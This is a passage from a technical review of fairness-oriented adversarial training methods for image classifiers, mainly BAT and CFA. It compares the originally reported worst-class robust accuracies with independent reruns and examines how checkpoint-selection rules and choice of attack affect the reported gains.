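BAT starts from two observations about ordinary adversarial training. Images in some classes take fewer attack steps to break than images in others, and successful attacks push images into some wrong classes much more often than others. Sun and colleagues call these problems source-class and target-class unfairness. In their PGD-AT model, classes that received more of the attacked images had lower robust accuracy. Classes whose images took more steps to break had higher robust accuracy, but that is close to true by definition.

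They also retrained PGD-AT on subsets of the CIFAR-10 classes. Removing four strong classes (car, frog, ship and truck) only raised worst-class robust accuracy under PGD from 18.8% to 19.5%. Removing the weak classes (bird, cat, deer and dog) raised it to 50.7%. The weak classes are therefore weak mainly because of one another.

For each training image, BAT runs up to ten PGD steps of 2/255 and stops as soon as the model makes a mistake. It keeps the last version that the model classified correctly, $x^c$, and the first version that it got wrong, $x^w$. If the image withstands all ten steps, BAT keeps the last two versions. The loss for one image is

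$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x^c), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x^w)\big) + \alpha\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U, f(x^c)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(U, f(x^w)\big)\Big],$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. The first two terms are TRADES with the boundary versions substituted. The terms in brackets push the outputs at the boundary toward uniform.

Stopping early gives fragile images a weaker training attack. An image that the model misclassifies after two steps has moved by about 4/255 at most, half the limit allowed at test time. If the model already misclassifies the original image, both stored versions are the original, and the $\beta$ term is zero. Weak classes contain more fragile images and more images that are already misclassified. FRL's remargining instead enlarges the training limit for weak classes. Sun and colleagues argue that excessive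 perturbations are hard to fit and lower accuracy, which is a good reason to expect better clean accuracy from BAT but not better robustness in weak classes.

The uniform terms limit how confident the model becomes. Cross-entropy alone keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches one. Adding $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(U, f(x^c))$ moves the minimum to

$$p_y = \frac{1+\alpha/K}{1+\alpha}.$$

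With ten classes and $\alpha = 1$, chosen here for illustration, that is 55% for the correct class and 5% for each of the others. This is label smoothing, a common technique that trains on labels giving a little probability to the wrong classes. The corresponding logit margin is $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$, whereas cross-entropy alone would increase it without limit.

However, flat outputs don't guarantee that wrong answers are spread evenly across classes. Suppose the model gives every attacked cat image a probability of 13% for dog, 12% for cat and about 9.4% for each other class. Each output is nearly uniform, but the model still classifies every attacked cat image as a dog.

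### The gain in the original paper

Sun and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with 20 PGD steps of 2/255. Converted from errors to accuracies, their CIFAR-10 results are (in percent):

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD, average | PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.1 | 18.8 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 87.2 | 72.2 | 48.3 | 20.3 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.2 | 63.7 | 52.6 | 26.2 |
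| BAT | 87.1 | 74.1 | 55.5 | 29.7 |

BAT's worst-class gain is 10.9 points over PGD-AT and 3.5 over TRADES at $\beta = 6$. The abstract's "+5-10%" therefore describes the gain over weaker baselines. BAT also beats TRADES at $\beta = 6$ in all four columns. It nearly matches the clean accuracy of TRADES at $\beta = 1$ and is more robust than TRADES at either setting, so these results show no trade-off.

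The gains elsewhere were smaller. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy was 6% for BAT and 3% for TRADES at $\beta = 6$, a difference of three test images. On ImageNette, it was 19.9% for BAT and 18.1% for TRADES.

Sun and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, but they put those results in the supplement. The gains reported in the main text were all measured under PGD.

An ablation, in which they removed parts of the method in turn, traces the CIFAR-10 gain to the uniform terms:

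| Versions with the uniform term | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD, average | PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85.0 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 26.1 |
| Last correct only | 83.3 | 69.2 | 53.9 | 25.5 |
| First wrong only | 82.5 | 63.8 | 56.3 | 29.7 |
| Both | 87.1 | 74.1 | 55.5 | 29.7 |

(The average of 52.1% in the first row may be a misprint for 53.1%, since the printed clean and boundary errors add up to 46.9%, not 47.9%.)

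Without the uniform terms, BAT's worst class does no better than that of TRADES. Oddly, either term alone lowers average clean accuracy, by 1.7 and 2.5 points, but the two together raise it by 2.1. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because average clean accuracy usually varies by only a few tenths of a point between training runs. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to the two terms working together, but they don't explain why combining them would reverse their individual effects.

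### Two reruns

Lee et al. and Zhao et al. each retrained BAT for their comparisons. The table compares it with TRADES, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (accuracies in percent). The A3 row comes from Lee et al. and the last three rows from Zhao et al.

| Test | BAT, average | TRADES, average | BAT, worst class | TRADES, worst class | Worst-class gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, original paper | 55.5 | 52.6 | 29.7 | 26.2 | +3.5 |
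| A3 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 17.8 | 21.3 | −3.5 |
| PGD, rerun | 49.6 | 51.8 | 22.7 | 30.4 | −7.7 |
| CW, rerun | 47.5 | 49.2 | 19.5 | 27.1 | −7.6 |
| AutoAttack, rerun | 48.2 | 48.2 | 20.7 | 25.9 | −5.2 |

The 3.5-point loss that Lee and colleagues measured is larger than the usual noise in a CIFAR-10 worst-class comparison, and it doesn't depend on their choice of schedule. BAT was 3.1 points behind TRADES when both used BAT's longer schedule, and 3.7 points behind when both used the schedule of the main TRADES model.

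BAT's gain over PGD-AT mostly disappears too. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, BAT's worst-class accuracy is 1.7 points higher than PGD-AT's under PGD, compared with 10.9 points higher in the original paper, and 0.4 points lower under CW. Lee and colleagues found that under A3, PGD-AT's worst-class accuracy is 18.3%, half a point higher than BAT's, and its average accuracy is 2.8 points higher.

On CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues found a worst-class accuracy of 0.2% for BAT and 1.3% for TRADES, a difference of about one test image. Zhao and colleagues measured average accuracy under AutoAttack over the ten weakest classes. On ResNet-18 it was 2.5% for BAT and 3.2% for TRADES, and on MobileNet-v2 it was 1.1% for BAT and 3.2% for TRADES. Of these two differences, only the one on MobileNet-v2 is clearly larger than sampling noise, and neither supports a gain for BAT.

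These results have not changed how later papers introduce the method. In April 2026, Shah and colleagues still listed BAT among the methods meant to equalize robustness across classes.

### The same attack, a different result

Even before any stronger attack is applied, the rerun results contradict a familiar explanation, that BAT's uniform terms flatten its outputs and so weaken PGD, as GAIRAT's flat outputs did.

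Sun et al. and Zhao et al. both used PGD with 20 steps of size 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their BAT models also have similar average clean accuracy, at 87.1% and 86.7%. Yet under PGD, the rerun's robust accuracy is 5.9 points lower on average and 7.0 points lower for the worst class. If BAT merely made models harder for PGD to attack without making them more robust, the retrained model should also have scored about 55%.

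By contrast, the TRADES baseline's worst-class accuracy under PGD rose from 26.2% in the original paper to 30.4% in the rerun. BAT's worst-class gain over TRADES under PGD therefore fell by 11.2 points, from +3.5 to −7.7. BAT's lower accuracy accounts for 7.0 of those points and TRADES's higher accuracy for 4.2. Even the 29.7% originally reported for BAT is below the rerun's TRADES result.

Stronger attacks don't reveal a hidden weakness in the retrained model either. From PGD to AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy drops 2.0 points with BAT and 4.5 with TRADES. The AutoAttack figure for BAT is doubtful, as explained below, but the CW results support the same conclusion. From PGD to CW, worst-class accuracy drops 3.2 points with BAT and 3.3 with TRADES. On MobileNet-v2, it drops 3.4 points with BAT and 4.0 with TRADES. By contrast, GAIRAT's average accuracy fell 22 points between the same two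 kinds of attack.

On CIFAR-100, testing with PGD rather than AutoAttack slightly favors BAT. BAT's average on ResNet-18 falls by 5.8 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 4.2 for TRADES, which turns BAT's lead of 0.7 points into a deficit of 1.0.

BAT compares much better with TRADES under FGSM than under PGD. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, BAT's average accuracy under FGSM is 61.0%, 4.3 points above TRADES. Replacing FGSM with PGD lowers BAT's average by 11.4 points but TRADES's by only 4.9. With FGSM alone, BAT would have appeared more robust than TRADES on average, though still not in its worst class.

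A generally weak PGD implementation is unlikely to explain the original result, because Sun and colleagues' average for TRADES is within a point of the rerun's. A lucky checkpoint could add a point or two to worst-class robustness, but average robustness is much steadier, and Zhao and colleagues also selected a favorable checkpoint. A different $\beta$ would normally change clean accuracy along with robustness, and clean accuracy matched. The remaining possibilities include a difference between the published code and the code used for the paper, and an error that affected only BAT's evaluation. Testing the original trained model would help to distinguish between them.

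### A point on the TRADES trade-off

The retrained BAT model has higher clean accuracy than TRADES at $\beta = 6$ and lower robust accuracy. Lowering $\beta$ in TRADES has the same effect, so BAT may just be an indirect way of choosing a smaller $\beta$. Lee and colleagues' TRADES models at different values of $\beta$ make it possible to check this on CIFAR-10 (accuracies in percent, robustness under A3):

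| Model | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 87.8 | 74.7 | 43.7 | 16.0 |
| BAT, own schedule | 87.2 | 74.0 | 45.9 | 17.8 |
| BAT, same schedule as TRADES | 86.7 | 72.0 | 45.9 | 17.6 |
| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 85.0 | 70.6 | 48.6 | 21.1 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 82.0 | 65.7 | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| TRADES, $\beta=9$ | 79.9 | 63.0 | 49.9 | 20.9 |

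In all four columns, both BAT models fall between TRADES at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 3$. The BAT model trained on the same schedule as TRADES is the better comparison, and its clean accuracy is 40% of the way from the $\beta = 1$ model to the $\beta = 3$ model. Linear interpolation to that point gives 45.7% average robust accuracy and 18.0% in the worst class. BAT has 45.9% and 17.6%, both within half a point of the interpolated values.

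On its own schedule, BAT is above the line by 1.1 points on average and 0.7 in the worst class. But the TRADES models in the table used a different schedule. They trained for 110 epochs, with learning rate reductions at epochs 100 and 105, while BAT's code trains for 200 epochs, with reductions at 100 and 150. Moving TRADES at $\beta = 6$ to BAT's schedule raised its clean accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered its average robustness by only 0.3, so the schedule alone could account for BAT's small lead.

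The straight line probably also underestimates TRADES. Average robustness rises by 4.9 points between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ but by only 1.2 between $\beta = 3$ and $\beta = 6$, which suggests that the actual curve lies above the line. A TRADES run at $\beta = 1.5$ or 2 would show whether it does.

This reading also explains BAT's real improvement on clean images. Its worst-class clean accuracy is 8.3 points above that of TRADES at $\beta = 6$, the largest gain among the fairness methods that Lee and colleagues compared. But TRADES at $\beta = 1$ does slightly better without any fairness technique. For robustness in the weakest class, TRADES at $\beta = 3$ is a better choice than BAT. Its worst-class robust accuracy is 3.5 points higher on the same schedule, though its average clean accuracy is 1.7 points lower.

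Sun and colleagues came close to this interpretation. They compared BAT with friendly adversarial training (FAT), an earlier method that also trains on attacked images just past the boundary. FAT had 87.5% clean accuracy, 48.5% average accuracy under PGD and 16.8% in its worst class. They noted that these results were close to those of TRADES at $\beta = 1$ and suggested that BAT's early stopping might play a similar role. They expected the uniform terms to supply the missing robustness, but in the reruns those terms apparently did not.

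The trade-off doesn't explain the results on every dataset. On STL-10, with the same schedule for both methods, Lee and colleagues measured average robustness of 24.0% for BAT and 31.4% for TRADES. In the worst class, robustness was 3.6% for BAT and 7.7% for TRADES. Clean accuracy was also lower with BAT, at 59.9% compared with 61.1%, although a smaller $\beta$ should have raised it. Sun and colleagues did not test BAT on STL-10, which has only 500 training images per class, so the method or its settings may transfer badly to it. The results on CIFAR-100 fit the trade-off better, since BAT has higher clean accuracy and lower average robustness, but Lee and colleagues did not vary $\beta$ there.

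### AutoAttack scores above CW

Zhao and colleagues' AutoAttack figures for BAT are higher than their CW figures, the same oddity as in their results for CFA on MobileNet-v2:

| Model on CIFAR-10 | CW, average | AutoAttack, average | CW, worst class | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, ResNet-18 | 47.49 | 48.18 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| BAT, MobileNet-v2 | 41.85 | 42.65 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
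| CFA, MobileNet-v2 | 48.62 | 50.68 | 23.2 | 23.9 |

This is technically possible because AutoAttack doesn't include this exact CW attack, so CW may break a few images that all four of AutoAttack's attacks miss. But for CFA, CW would have to break about 200 more of the 10,000 test images than those four attacks do together. For the other 41 adversarially trained models that Zhao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, average accuracy is between 0.5 and 2.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under CW.

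The 48.18% average suggests that AutoAttack was not run on a small sample of the test images. Researchers sometimes use a sample because the attack is slow, which would make the two columns hard to compare, but with 1,000 images every average would be a multiple of 0.1%. A more likely cause is that the two attacks ran on different checkpoints, or that the evaluation code prepared the images differently for each attack. Many models rescale color values before processing them, and if the code for one attack handled that step differently, the attacker's effective limit would change. BAT and CFA come from separate codebases, so such a mismatch could affect them but not the other methods. A copying error is also possible.

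If both attacks used the same model and the same limit, the lower figure is the better estimate, and BAT's worst-class accuracy on ResNet-18 is at most 19.5%. BAT would then trail TRADES by 6.4 points instead of 5.2. For the other ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy is 0.8 to 3.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under CW. A similar drop from 19.5% would put BAT between 16.3% and 18.7%, which includes the 17.8% that Lee and colleagues measured with A3.

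If the CW attack instead exceeded its limit, the AutoAttack figure could be correct, and BAT would still be 5.2 points behind TRADES. The PGD comparison and the separate A3 results also favor TRADES, so the reversal on ResNet-18 doesn't depend on the doubtful numbers.

On MobileNet-v2, whether BAT or TRADES does better in the worst class depends on which figure is right. Under AutoAttack, BAT is 1.3 points ahead, at 23.4% to 22.1%. If each model's lowest result is used instead, BAT is 0.5 points behind. Both differences are within the noise, so the results don't establish a gain or a loss in the worst class. BAT's average robustness is lower than that of TRADES, by at least 3.6 points under every attack stronger than FGSM.

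## CFA: class-wise calibration, weight averaging and the choice of checkpoint

Unlike BAT, class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA) had higher worst-class accuracy than TRADES in both studies that re-ran it on CIFAR-10, but the size of the gain is less certain. With a ResNet-18, Lee and colleagues measured a gain of 6.3 points under A3, while Zhao and colleagues measured 0.8 points under AutoAttack. CFA's worst-class accuracy differed by less than a point between the two studies, so most of the disagreement comes from the TRADES baseline.

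### Weaker training attacks for weak classes

In *CFA*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight PGD-AT models on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacked each with ten PGD steps at 8/255. Between epochs 101 and 120, when the models were most robust, raising the training limit kept helping the strong classes, but raising it past 8/255 hurt bird, cat and deer. Between epochs 181 and 200, larger limits helped every class, which Wei and colleagues attribute to reduced robust overfitting.

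The first part of CFA, class-wise calibrated margin (CCM), therefore gives weak classes a smaller limit. After each epoch it sets

$$\epsilon_k \leftarrow (\lambda_1 + t_k)\,\epsilon,$$

where $t_k$ is the robust accuracy of class $k$ on the training images in that epoch. With TRADES, $\lambda_1$ is 0.3. A class with 40% training accuracy then gets a limit of 5.6/255, and one with 80% gets 8.8/255. If the limit becomes too small for a class, its training accuracy rises and the limit grows again.

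FRL's remargining does the opposite and enlarges the limits of weak classes. Wei and colleagues argue that this mostly reduces overfitting late in training and does little to improve the best checkpoint.

Class-wise calibrated regularization (CCR) applies the same idea to the weight $\beta$ in TRADES. It sets $\beta_k \leftarrow (\lambda_2 + t_k)\,\beta$ and divides the loss of each image by $1+\beta_k$:

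$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta_y \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_y} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)}{1+\beta_y}$$

The adjustments are small at $\beta = 6$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$. A class with 40% training accuracy gets $\beta_k = 5.4$, and one with 80% gets 7.8. After division by $1 + \beta_k$, the clean loss has about 38% more weight for the weaker class than for the stronger one, and the KL term has a weight of 0.84 for the weaker class and 0.89 for the stronger.

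Wei and colleagues also prove, for a toy problem with two classes, that the harder class loses more clean accuracy and gains less robustness than the easier class when the training attack is stronger. The harder class still becomes somewhat more robust, so the proof supports smaller limits only as a way to protect clean accuracy. The evidence that they raise robustness comes from the experiments. In practice, though, CFA doesn't protect clean accuracy. Its average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.9 points below that of TRADES in Wei and colleagues' tests and 2.8 points below in Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 results.

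### Averaging only the fair checkpoints

The third part modifies weight averaging, a common technique that keeps a running average of a network's weights and uses the averaged network as the final model. The usual version is an exponential moving average (EMA):

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights at the end of an epoch and $\bar\theta$ is the average. CFA uses $\alpha = 0.85$ and starts averaging at epoch 50 of 200. With this $\alpha$, the ten most recent checkpoints make up about 80% of the average.

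Fairness-aware weight averaging (FAWA) includes a checkpoint in the average only if its worst-class robust accuracy on validation images is at least 20%. If every checkpoint meets this threshold, FAWA is the same as EMA, and if none does, the averaged network stops changing.

The validation set is 2% of the training images, or 100 per class on CIFAR-10, so the condition is a rough filter. A class with a true robust accuracy of 24% would score below 20% on those images about one time in seven. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* lists CFA's reliance on extra validation data and on empirical adjustments to each class's settings among the differences between CFA and its own method.

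### The original results

Wei and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack and averaged five runs of each method. They reported the checkpoint with the highest sum of average and worst-class robustness ("best") as well as the last one. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 variant, robust accuracies were (in percent):

| Method | Best, average | Best, worst class | Last, average | Last, worst class |
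|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.7 | 20.1 | 43.0 | 15.5 |
| PGD-AT + EMA | 49.6 | 21.3 | 44.3 | 18.1 |
| PGD-AT + CFA | 50.1 | 24.4 | 47.7 | 20.5 |
| TRADES | 48.3 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 18.5 |
| TRADES + EMA | 49.7 | 24.2 | 48.3 | 20.7 |
| TRADES + CFA | 50.1 | 26.5 | 49.3 | 21.5 |
| FRL | 45.9 | 25.4 | 44.7 | 23.1 |

At the best checkpoints, CFA was 4.8 points more robust than TRADES in the worst class and 1.8 points more robust on average. Against TRADES with weight averaging (EMA), its gains were 2.3 points in the worst class and 0.4 on average, so most of the rise in average robustness comes from weight averaging, which any defense could use. At the last checkpoints, CFA's worst-class gain over TRADES with EMA was only 0.8 points. FRL's worst class was more robust than CFA's at these checkpoints, though its average robustness was 4.6 points lower.

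Wei and colleagues also tested on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with perturbations limited to 4/255. On the weakest fifth of the classes, accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.7% for TRADES, 4.1% with EMA and 5.5% with CFA.

### How much the fairness condition adds

Lee and colleagues took CFA apart under A3, using CFA's training schedule and averaging over late checkpoints (accuracies in percent):

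| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean, average | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.1 | 48.9 | 20.42 ± 1.69 |
| + EMA | 84.0 | 50.6 | 22.16 ± 0.41 |
| + CCM and CCR | 81.7 | 49.8 | 22.58 ± 1.72 |
| + CCM, CCR and EMA | 81.7 | 51.0 | 23.16 ± 0.10 |
| + CCM, CCR and FAWA | 79.8 | 50.8 | 27.62 ± 0.04 |

Calibration and ordinary weight averaging (EMA) together raise the worst class's accuracy by 2.7 points. Replacing EMA with FAWA adds another 4.5 points, so FAWA's fairness condition accounts for more than 60% of the total 7.2-point gain.

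FAWA's condition matters much less in Wei and colleagues' ablation. Without CCM and CCR, replacing EMA with FAWA raised worst-class robust accuracy by 0.9 points for TRADES (from 24.2% to 25.1%) and by 1.8 points for PGD-AT. Calibration alone raised it by 2.1 points for TRADES, from 21.7% to 23.8%.

The timing of the measurements may explain the difference. Wei and colleagues evaluated each method at its best checkpoint, while Lee and colleagues evaluated late checkpoints, when robust overfitting may already have begun. If most late checkpoints fail the 20% condition, FAWA would work largely as early stopping, because it keeps an average from earlier in training while EMA continues to add the worse checkpoints.

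Two details in Lee and colleagues' table fit this reading. The FAWA model's clean accuracy is 1.9 points below the EMA version's, and Wei and colleagues also found that CFA had lower clean accuracy at its best checkpoint (80.4%) than at its last (83.0%). The FAWA model also hardly changed between checkpoints. Its spread of 0.04 points is smaller than the change a single test image would make, so nearly all the scores were identical. That is surprisingly little variation for three separate training runs, since Wei and colleagues' five runs had a spread of 0.4 points. The 27.62% may come from fewer runs than the other rows, or the ± values may mainly reflect differences between neighboring epochs.

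The jump did not recur elsewhere. On STL-10, Lee and colleagues found 7.63% with EMA and 7.69% with FAWA. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 1.53% and 1.67%, and FAWA lowered average robustness by three points. They also added each kind of averaging to DAFA on CIFAR-10, where the worst class was already at 29.7%. EMA raised it to 30.0% and FAWA to 30.5%. The small difference is unsurprising, since a condition set at 20% should reject few checkpoints of such a model.

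### Worst-class accuracy from one epoch to the next

FAWA responds to a problem that Wei and colleagues documented in ordinary PGD-AT. Between epochs 101 and 120, worst-class accuracy often changed by nearly ten points from one epoch to the next, while average robustness changed by less than one. Average robustness peaked at epoch 108, at 53.2% under ten-step PGD, when worst-class accuracy was 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average had fallen to 52.6%, but worst-class accuracy had risen to 28.1%.

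That is a 4.6-point difference without any fairness technique, nearly as large as the 4.8-point gain reported for CFA. Because the average barely moves, a gain in one class must be mostly offset by losses in others. If the same class was worst at both epochs, the other nine lost about 1.2 points each on average. With FAWA, the worst class's accuracy changed by less than a point between neighboring epochs.

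Sampling error is not the main cause, because the test images stay the same from epoch to epoch.

### A gain that shrinks under AutoAttack

Zhao and colleagues measured CFA and TRADES under several attacks. The table gives CFA's worst-class gain in points, except for CIFAR-100, where it gives the gain in the average over the ten weakest classes.

| Dataset and network | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
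| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +2.9 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | +0.9 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +2.8 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-v2 | +0.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

In three of the four rows, the gain is smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. The exception is MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-10, where CFA's AutoAttack score is doubtful because it is higher than its CW score. Using the CW score instead would reduce the gain from 1.8 to 1.1 points.

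These results suggest that PGD overstates CFA's robustness slightly more than it does TRADES's. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, worst-class robustness falls by 5.8 points from PGD to CW for CFA and by 3.3 for TRADES. GAIRAT showed a similar but far larger drop. CFA's advantage in average robustness shrinks less, from 2.6 points under PGD to 2.2 under AutoAttack.

One checkpoint per method is not enough to establish even this modest effect. When the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack, the number of correctly classified images in the worst class, out of 1,000, falls by 66 for CFA and by 45 for TRADES. The difference of 21 images is only about twice its standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs. A checkpoint from the next epoch might also have a different worst class, or outputs that weaken PGD to a different degree. Running both attacks on several checkpoints from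 several training runs would give a firmer answer.

### A stable defense and a shifting baseline

The available comparisons on CIFAR-10 agree about CFA and disagree about TRADES (worst-class robust accuracy in percent, with ResNet-18 or a close variant):

| Source | Attack | Checkpoints | TRADES | CFA | Gain | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | AutoAttack | Best sum, five runs | 21.7 | 26.5 | +4.8 | +1.8 |
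| Lee and colleagues, CFA's setup | A3 | Late epochs averaged | 20.4 | 27.6 | +7.2 | +1.9 |
| Lee and colleagues, common setup | A3 | Last epochs averaged | 21.3 | 27.0 | +5.7 | −1.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack | Best sum, one checkpoint | 25.9 | 26.7 | +0.8 | +2.2 |

CFA's scores are within 1.1 points of one another, while TRADES's scores span 5.5 points. The gains in the last two rows differ by 4.9 points, with 4.6 points coming from the difference in TRADES's scores and 0.3 from the difference in CFA's.

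The difference in attacks can account for very little of the 4.6-point gap between the two TRADES models, because A3 and AutoAttack give nearly the same results. The checkpoint rule can account for more. By the same rough estimate as for FRL, the best of ten late TRADES epochs would beat their average by about 1.8 points.

That leaves more than two points to be explained by differences in training, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that training accounts for even more. They used the same attack and essentially the same checkpoint rule as Zhao and colleagues, yet their TRADES models averaged 21.7%, with a spread of 0.5 points over five runs. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025), which proposes a penalty on confusion between classes, gives 20.7% for TRADES even though it reports the best results under AutoAttack. (Its CFA scores match Wei and colleagues'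 and are probably not a new measurement.) A lucky epoch is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 25.9%. Some other part of the training probably helped, such as the implementation, the exact network or the optimizer settings. The learning-rate schedule is a less likely cause, because Lee and colleagues tried several and TRADES never rose above 21.5%.

If others can reproduce the 25.9% model, plain TRADES nearly matches CFA in the worst class, and CFA's main benefit is a higher average. But Zhao and colleagues ran each rival method in its original settings, so CFA may have been trained without whatever helped their TRADES model. The decisive test would add CFA to that TRADES setup and compare results with and without it over several runs.

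### Rules for choosing a checkpoint

Even with identical training, the rule for choosing checkpoints can change a gain. In this invented example, a baseline and a steadier defense each have four late checkpoints (robust accuracy in percent):

| Epoch | Baseline, average | Baseline, worst class | Defense, average | Defense, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 49.0 | 20 | 49.2 | 24 |
| 102 | 48.8 | 25 | 49.3 | 25 |
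| 103 | 49.4 | 19 | 49.1 | 24 |
| 104 | 49.2 | 22 | 49.2 | 25 |

Lee and colleagues average results over late epochs for most methods, which here gives a gain of 3 points. This average describes a typical checkpoint, but a careful user might keep a different one.

When checkpoints are chosen for the best average robustness, a common rule in adversarial training, CFA's worst-class robustness is 6 points higher than the baseline's. But this rule selects the baseline's checkpoint from epoch 103, when its worst-class robustness is at its lowest. Average robustness predicts worst-class robustness so poorly that the choice is nearly random for the worst class and could as easily have favored the baseline.

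Wei and colleagues choose the checkpoint with the highest sum of average and worst-class robustness. Zhao and colleagues use the mean of the two, which selects the same checkpoint. In the example, the gain is zero. Average robustness hardly varies late in training, so this rule mostly picks the epoch with the highest worst-class robustness. A baseline that fluctuates a lot benefits more from the rule than a steady defense. CFA is unusually steady because of FAWA, so the rule probably makes its gain look smaller than an average over late epochs would.

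The most generous rule is to report the best result on the test data, as Lee and colleagues did for FRL's worst class. Part of the selected checkpoint's advantage is then luck with those images. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally robust and that any two differ on 100 of the 1,000 test images in the worst class. The best of the 20 would appear about 1.3 points more robust than it is. The best-sum rule has the same problem if it uses test images. Wei and colleagues describe validation images for FAWA, but they don't mention any for choosing the checkpoints they report.

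This bias largely cancels in the gain if the defense and the baseline fluctuate equally and go through the same search. It inflates the gain when the defense gets a wider search, for example because its developers also try several settings and keep the one with the best test result. It also inflates the gain when a paper compares the best checkpoint of its own method with the last checkpoint of the baseline. In Wei and colleagues' results, the worst-class accuracy of CFA's best checkpoint is 8.0 points above that of TRADES's last checkpoint. The difference is 4.8 points between the two methods' best checkpoints and 3.0 points between their last ones.

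Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation images removes this bias. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (May 2026) does this for datasets in which some classes have few images, and reports both the checkpoint with the best validation robustness under PGD and the last one. For a claim about the worst class, however, the validation score would also have to include robustness on that class. A rule based on average robustness alone would have picked epoch 108 of Wei and colleagues' PGD-AT model and missed the fairer checkpoint at epoch 110.

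## WAT, CFOL and FAAL: training for the worst class

CFA minimizes the average loss over images while adjusting the settings for each class. Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) instead minimizes the loss of whichever class is doing worst. Class focused online learning (CFOL) and fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL) share this aim.

WAT's gain has held up best in other researchers' tests. In five studies on CIFAR-10 with small networks, WAT's worst-class robustness under AutoAttack or A3 was 3.6 to 10.0 points higher than TRADES's, but its average robustness was 2 to 3.5 points lower.

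### The shared objective

Let $R_k(\theta)$ be the average loss on attacked images of class $k$. The three methods all start from

$$\min_\theta \max_{w \in W} \sum_{k} w_k R_k(\theta),$$

where the class weights $w_k$ add up to one and $W$ is the set of weightings that the inner maximization may choose from. If $W$ contains only equal weights, this is ordinary adversarial training. If it contains every possible weighting, the maximum puts all the weight on the class with the highest loss, and the problem becomes $\min_\theta \max_k R_k(\theta)$.

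Training strictly for the worst class would mean training only on cats until dogs became the worst class, then only on dogs. WAT and CFOL avoid these abrupt switches by changing the class weights a little at a time. FAAL keeps the class weights close to equal.

Fixed weights are hard to choose well. Li and Liu varied the weight of the cat class in TRADES and divided the rest equally among the other classes. Raising cat's share from 5% to 15% raised worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and hardly changed the average, but raising it further to 25% lowered both. An equal share is 10%, so part of the 23.1% gain came from correcting the underweighting of cats at 5%.

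Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), who introduced CFOL in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, measured the class accuracies of a PGD-AT model and then trained a new model, sampling the weak classes more often. The new model's worst-class accuracy was 21.8% or 23.3%, depending on how strongly they adjusted the sampling, compared with 23.5% for the original. Sampling weights that suit a finished model don't necessarily suit a new one, which may be a reason to adjust them during training.

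### How each method sets its weights

WAT sets aside 300 training images per class on CIFAR-10 and measures the TRADES loss on them after each epoch. It then applies Hedge, a standard algorithm for repeated games that shifts weight toward the options with the highest accumulated payoff. Here, a high loss counts as a high payoff:

$$w_k^{t+1} = \frac{\exp\big(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} L_k^{val}(f^i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} \exp\big(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} L_j^{val}(f^i)\big)}$$

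$L_k^{val}(f^i)$ is the validation loss of class $k$ after epoch $i$, and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Option 0 is the average loss over all classes, so every class still influences training. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so there are eleven weights, each starting at 1/11, or 9.1%.

Suppose that after the first epoch cat has a loss of 2.0 and each of the other nine classes has a loss of 1.0, so the average is 1.1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the exponentials are $e^{0.2} = 1.221$ for cat, $e^{0.1} = 1.105$ for each other class and $e^{0.11} = 1.116$ for the average. They add up to 12.28, so cat's new weight is $1.221/12.28 = 9.9\%$ and each other class gets 9.0%.

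One update changes little, but the losses accumulate. If the gap never closed, the total weights, including each class's share of the average option, would be:

| Epochs with this gap | Cat | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 66.4% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 93.4% | 0.7% |

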